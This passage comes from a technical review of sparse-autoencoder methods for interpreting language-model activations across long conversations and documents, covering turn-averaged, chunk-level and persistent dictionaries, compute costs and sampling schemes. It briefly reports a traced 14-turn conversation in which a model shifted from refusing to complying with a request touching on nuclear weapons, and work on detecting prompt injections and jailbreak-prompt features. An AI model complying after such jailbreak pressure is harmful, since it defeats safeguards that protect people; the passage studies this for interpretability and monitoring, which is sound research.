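Neither kind of dictionary can replace the other. The ordinary dictionary's error, as a share of the activations' squared length, was 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on turn averages. The turn-averaged dictionary's error was 0.097 on averages but 1.80 on tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from always returning zero. A nested version, in which half the latents reconstruct the average and all of them together reconstruct each token, had errors of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens.

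At four layers, turn-averaged dictionaries trained only on the assistant's replies had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on users' messages as on replies. Adding users' messages to the sample removed most of the gap.

The researchers then asked a language model to judge lists of latent descriptions. Turn-averaged lists won 88% of comparisons on how completely they described a turn. Ordinary latents identified the correct turn among ten candidates 95% of the time, against 74% for turn-averaged ones, because they pick up distinctive words. The size of the turn-averaged lists' advantage in completeness is uncertain, since four ways of setting up the judge gave average win rates from 49% to 83%.

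The evidence on long documents comes from two texts that the researchers chose from about 50, one on investment and one on computer graphics. The ordinary dictionary's list had no latent for macroeconomics in the first or for computer graphics in the second. But each list contained only the 128 latents with the highest total activation over the document, so the dictionary could still have a latent for either subject that ranked lower. Both subjects are also present throughout their documents, which makes them slow features.

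### Tracing a reply across a conversation

Averaging activations over each turn also shrinks the attribution graphs used in circuit tracing. With 128 latents per layer and four layers, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes if each node covers a turn, and 128,000 if each covers a token. For a 200,000-token transcript split into 400 turns, the counts would be about 205,000 and 102 million.

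In a 14-turn conversation, the model moved from refusing a request to complying, and finally to repetitive nonsense. The researchers traced the repetition back to a latent for jailbreak prompts, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they repeated this with ordinary latents, they found none for jailbreak prompts, and instead traced the repetition to latents for chemical names and JSON, a data format. This result comes from one conversation and a graph assembled by hand.

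The broader tests support turn averaging more for its compactness than for its accuracy. Eight questions were each written to draw on one paragraph of a 12-paragraph system prompt. The share of the graph's influence coming from that paragraph rose for every question, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and by almost the same amount for all three types of dictionary. In 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, the turn-averaged graphs left more of the model's computation unexplained than the others. The predicted effects between latents also matched the measured ones less closely as conversations grew longer, which is a concern for applying the method to long transcripts.

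A turn-averaged dictionary could learn a deep-context feature if the feature lasted for most of a turn and the sample included turns late in long conversations. An agent's awareness that it is stuck might last that long. But if a contradiction were represented at only one token of a 170-token reply, averaging would shrink it by a factor of 170. The same dilution made probes that average over tokens miss attacks in long Gemini prompts.

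Shorter spans reduce the dilution. The earlier *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) averaged activations over each sentence of reasoning models' step-by-step reasoning. Its sample had 430,122 sentences from 12,102 prompts, about 36 per prompt, so most sentences came after only a few dozen others.

### Reconstructing or predicting a chunk

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, cut documents into pairs of neighbouring passages, A and B, each 32 to 512 tokens long. They averaged the activations over each passage, giving μ_A and μ_B, and trained three kinds of dictionary:

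- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the passage it receives, with loss ‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_A‖².
- Cross-Chunk predicts the other passage, with loss ½‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ½‖x̂(μ_B) − μ_A‖².
- Joint-Chunk does both, with a weight of 0.8 on reconstruction and 0.2 on prediction. Only half of its latents contribute to the prediction.

Predicting the neighbouring passage should favour meaning over wording. Two passages about the same volcanic eruption may share hardly any words, so the subject of one helps predict the other but its phrasing does not.

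All the dictionaries had 65,536 latents and were trained on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base over the same billion tokens of the Pile. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 random latents from each, and it found a consistent meaning, rather than a pattern of words or formatting, in 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents and 17.2% of latents in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. They also tested retrieval on pairs of passages that shared little vocabulary. Given one passage, Cross-Chunk ranked the other in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level dictionary.

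The researchers tested whether latents could detect backtracking, where a text describes someone abandoning a plan and trying another. After they rewrote the passages to remove cue words such as "wait", one Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of them, while the latents from both token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. But the rewriting also removed words on which the token-level latents had been active, so the test was especially hard for them. On the original passages, a token-level dictionary did best on average across five kinds of reasoning.

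Wang and colleagues ran each passage through the model separately and restarted its positions at zero, so no activation had more than 511 tokens of context. None of these dictionaries could therefore learn a feature that occurs only in contexts longer than 512 tokens.

Running whole documents through the model and then averaging over passages would fix this for Mean-Chunk. In Cross-Chunk, however, activations in B could then carry information about A, which would make predicting A from B too easy. Predicting only B from A would avoid that, but a feature that first appears in B, in response to the text there, would be hard to predict and so unlikely to get a latent. Predicting a neighbour therefore suits features that persist across passages, however long the context.

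### Giving each latent a memory

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the single token as the unit of reconstruction but trains on runs of 256 consecutive tokens. Each latent j has a state hⱼ, which combines its previous state with its new activation aⱼ:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states, and training sets the persistence coefficient λⱼ of each latent. Suppose a latent activates at 10 on one token and then stops. With λ = 0.1, its state on that token and the next two is 9, 0.9 and 0.09. With λ = 0.9, the state is 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and it takes between six and seven tokens to halve.

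As the previous section described, lengthening the training windows from 32 to 512 tokens barely changed these coefficients, possibly because latents from distant tokens do little to reduce the squared error that the dictionary is trained to minimise. In an ordinary Pythia-160M dictionary, the correction based on past latents removed 0.89% of the error at a distance of one token and 0.22% at 32 tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction fell from about 0.40% at one token to 0.02% at 16 tokens.

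The language models' own activations persist longer than that. After a latent activates, later activations remain partly aligned with its direction, and the alignment fades roughly as the distance in tokens to the power −0.32. At 512 tokens it would be about 14% of its value at one token, compared with under 1% in text assembled from unrelated sentences. Language models therefore have slowly varying directions, but a state that shrinks by a fixed proportion at every token doesn't match such a gradual decline well.

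Similar arithmetic applies to the prompt-injection test, in which the 1% of latents with the highest coefficients still carried a signal up to 350 tokens after the injected text. The highest coefficient among the paper's example latents is 0.918, and at that rate a state shrinks to about a ten-trillionth of its size over 350 tokens. Unless the top 1% includes latents with coefficients close to the maximum of 0.999, most of the signal must come from the same latents activating again. That would mean the language model still represents something about the injection hundreds of tokens later, and the dictionary isn't merely carrying the signal forward.

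The slow latents activated more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, so a recipe that discards punctuation to avoid extreme activations might also discard tokens where these latents are active. They mostly represent the subject of the text. In one test on passages spliced from different subjects, a classifier using only the slowest latents identified the current subject almost as well as one using latents chosen using the subject labels.

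A memory alone doesn't produce a deep-context feature, because each latent carries forward only its own activation. If a file contradicts an earlier one, the state might hold traces of both claims, but the update doesn't combine them into a latent for the contradiction. Such a latent could form only if the language model represents the contradiction and the sample contains examples of it.

### Long windows with few tokens kept

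A dictionary gets examples of deep-context features only if the language model runs on long text. Some recent work has used moderately longer windows. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained its GPT-4o dictionary on pretraining text in windows of 1,024 tokens, sixteen times as long as those of Gao and colleagues, and then applied it to chat conversations.

The closest published example of keeping a few positions from each long window comes from a different technique. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a language model to generate the text that produced a given activation. For one stage of training, the researchers processed the first 2,048 tokens of 62,504 documents and kept eight positions from each, spread evenly over contexts of 64 to 2,048 tokens. This produced 500,000 activations and required processing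 up to 256 tokens for each one. The previous stage used only contexts of 8 to 64 tokens.

The table estimates the computation needed for a billion dictionary activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using the earlier rough count of how attention computation grows with length. The last column gives the language model's computation relative to the first row.

| Window (tokens) | Positions kept | Separate windows | Tokens processed | Relative computation |
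|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | All | 977,000 | 1 billion | 1 |
| 8,192 | 512 | 1.95 million | 16 billion | 18 |
| 32,768 | 1,024 | 977,000 | 32 billion | 51 |
| 131,072 | 8,192 | 122,000 | 16 billion | 55 |
| 131,072 | 1,024 | 977,000 | 128 billion | 440 |

The sampling schemes in rows three and four take about the same compute. The fourth reaches four times as far into each document but draws on an eighth as many of them, so it is more likely to miss a feature that occurs in few documents.

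Reusing 40 million unique activations, as in the earlier estimate for transcripts, would cut the number of tokens processed by a factor of 25 in every row. If the dictionary is trained on the middle layer, the language model's forward pass can also stop there.

The increase in total computation depends on the size of the dictionary. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, and the encoder of a 32,768-latent dictionary has 134 million. At that size, running the language model takes nearly all the computation, so the second row needs about 15 times as much in total as the first. With a million latents, the encoder alone has 4.3 billion weights and training also updates the decoder, so the total only roughly triples. These estimates assume a middle-layer dictionary and no shortcuts for sparse latents.

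### Sampling by depth

Random selection preserves the documents' mix of token positions, so it yields few late positions from web text and few early ones from long transcripts.

Position-stratified sampling sets the mixture directly. The researcher divides positions into bands and draws a chosen share p from each, so a feature's frequency in the sample becomes

ρ = the sum over bands b of p_b × r_b

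where r_b is the share of activations in band b that contain the feature. Suppose the bands for a collection of 200,000-token transcripts end at 1,024, 16,384 and 200,000 tokens, and a feature for the user's opening instructions is active on one in 1,000 tokens in the first band and nowhere else. Under random sampling it appears once in about 195,000 activations. With a third of the sample from each band, it appears once in 3,000. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an even chance of getting a latent would take about 195,000 live latents in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

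Equal bands would make a feature confined to the deepest band rarer, from one in about 1,090 activations to one in 3,000. That is still common enough for a small dictionary to learn.

Statisticians often correct for uneven sampling by weighting each example by its natural share divided by its sampled share. Using these weights in the training loss would restore the original balance in the average gradient and cancel the boost to rare depths, so someone trying to learn rare features should leave them out. The weights are still useful for reporting an error that reflects normal use.

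Stratified sampling costs no more than random sampling from the same windows. Nobody appears to have published a trial of it for dictionaries.

### Further training on long transcripts

Researchers can also take a finished dictionary and continue training it on long text, as He and colleagues suggested for their Llama dictionaries. Continued training on new text is established practice, but the published examples changed the subject matter of the text rather than how far into the context the tokens were. Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 chat dictionaries were first trained on pretraining text, as described earlier. *Resa* (2025) trains an existing dictionary further on activations from a reasoning model, to transfer that model's reasoning ability to another. The new text deliberately contains no chains of reasoning, so this work provides little evidence about long transcripts.

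Other groups have trained dictionaries from scratch on reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained its dictionary for reasoning mode on 108 million tokens in sequences of 1,024 tokens, so longer chains of reasoning don't fit in one sequence. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) used the full OpenThoughts-114K collection of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and reports good FVU, though this average can hide missing latents, as explained earlier.

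Further training on only long transcripts will shift the latents that remain active towards those transcripts, so they may describe ordinary text less well. Mixing in some of the original activations limits this. Because the existing latents already reconstruct most of each activation, a rare new feature may still fail to get its own latent.

An alternative is to freeze the old dictionary and train a small second one on what it leaves unexplained at deep positions:

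x̂ = Dz + b + D′z′

where D′ and z′ belong to the second dictionary. This protects the old latents and makes the additions easy to inspect. Some of them would capture ordinary errors that also occur in short text, so researchers would need a control, a second dictionary trained the same way on the leftover error from short windows. As in the experiment proposed earlier, the candidates for deep-context features would be latents that recur across seeds and never appear in the control. This version would take far less computation, because the second dictionaries could be small and the old one already exists.
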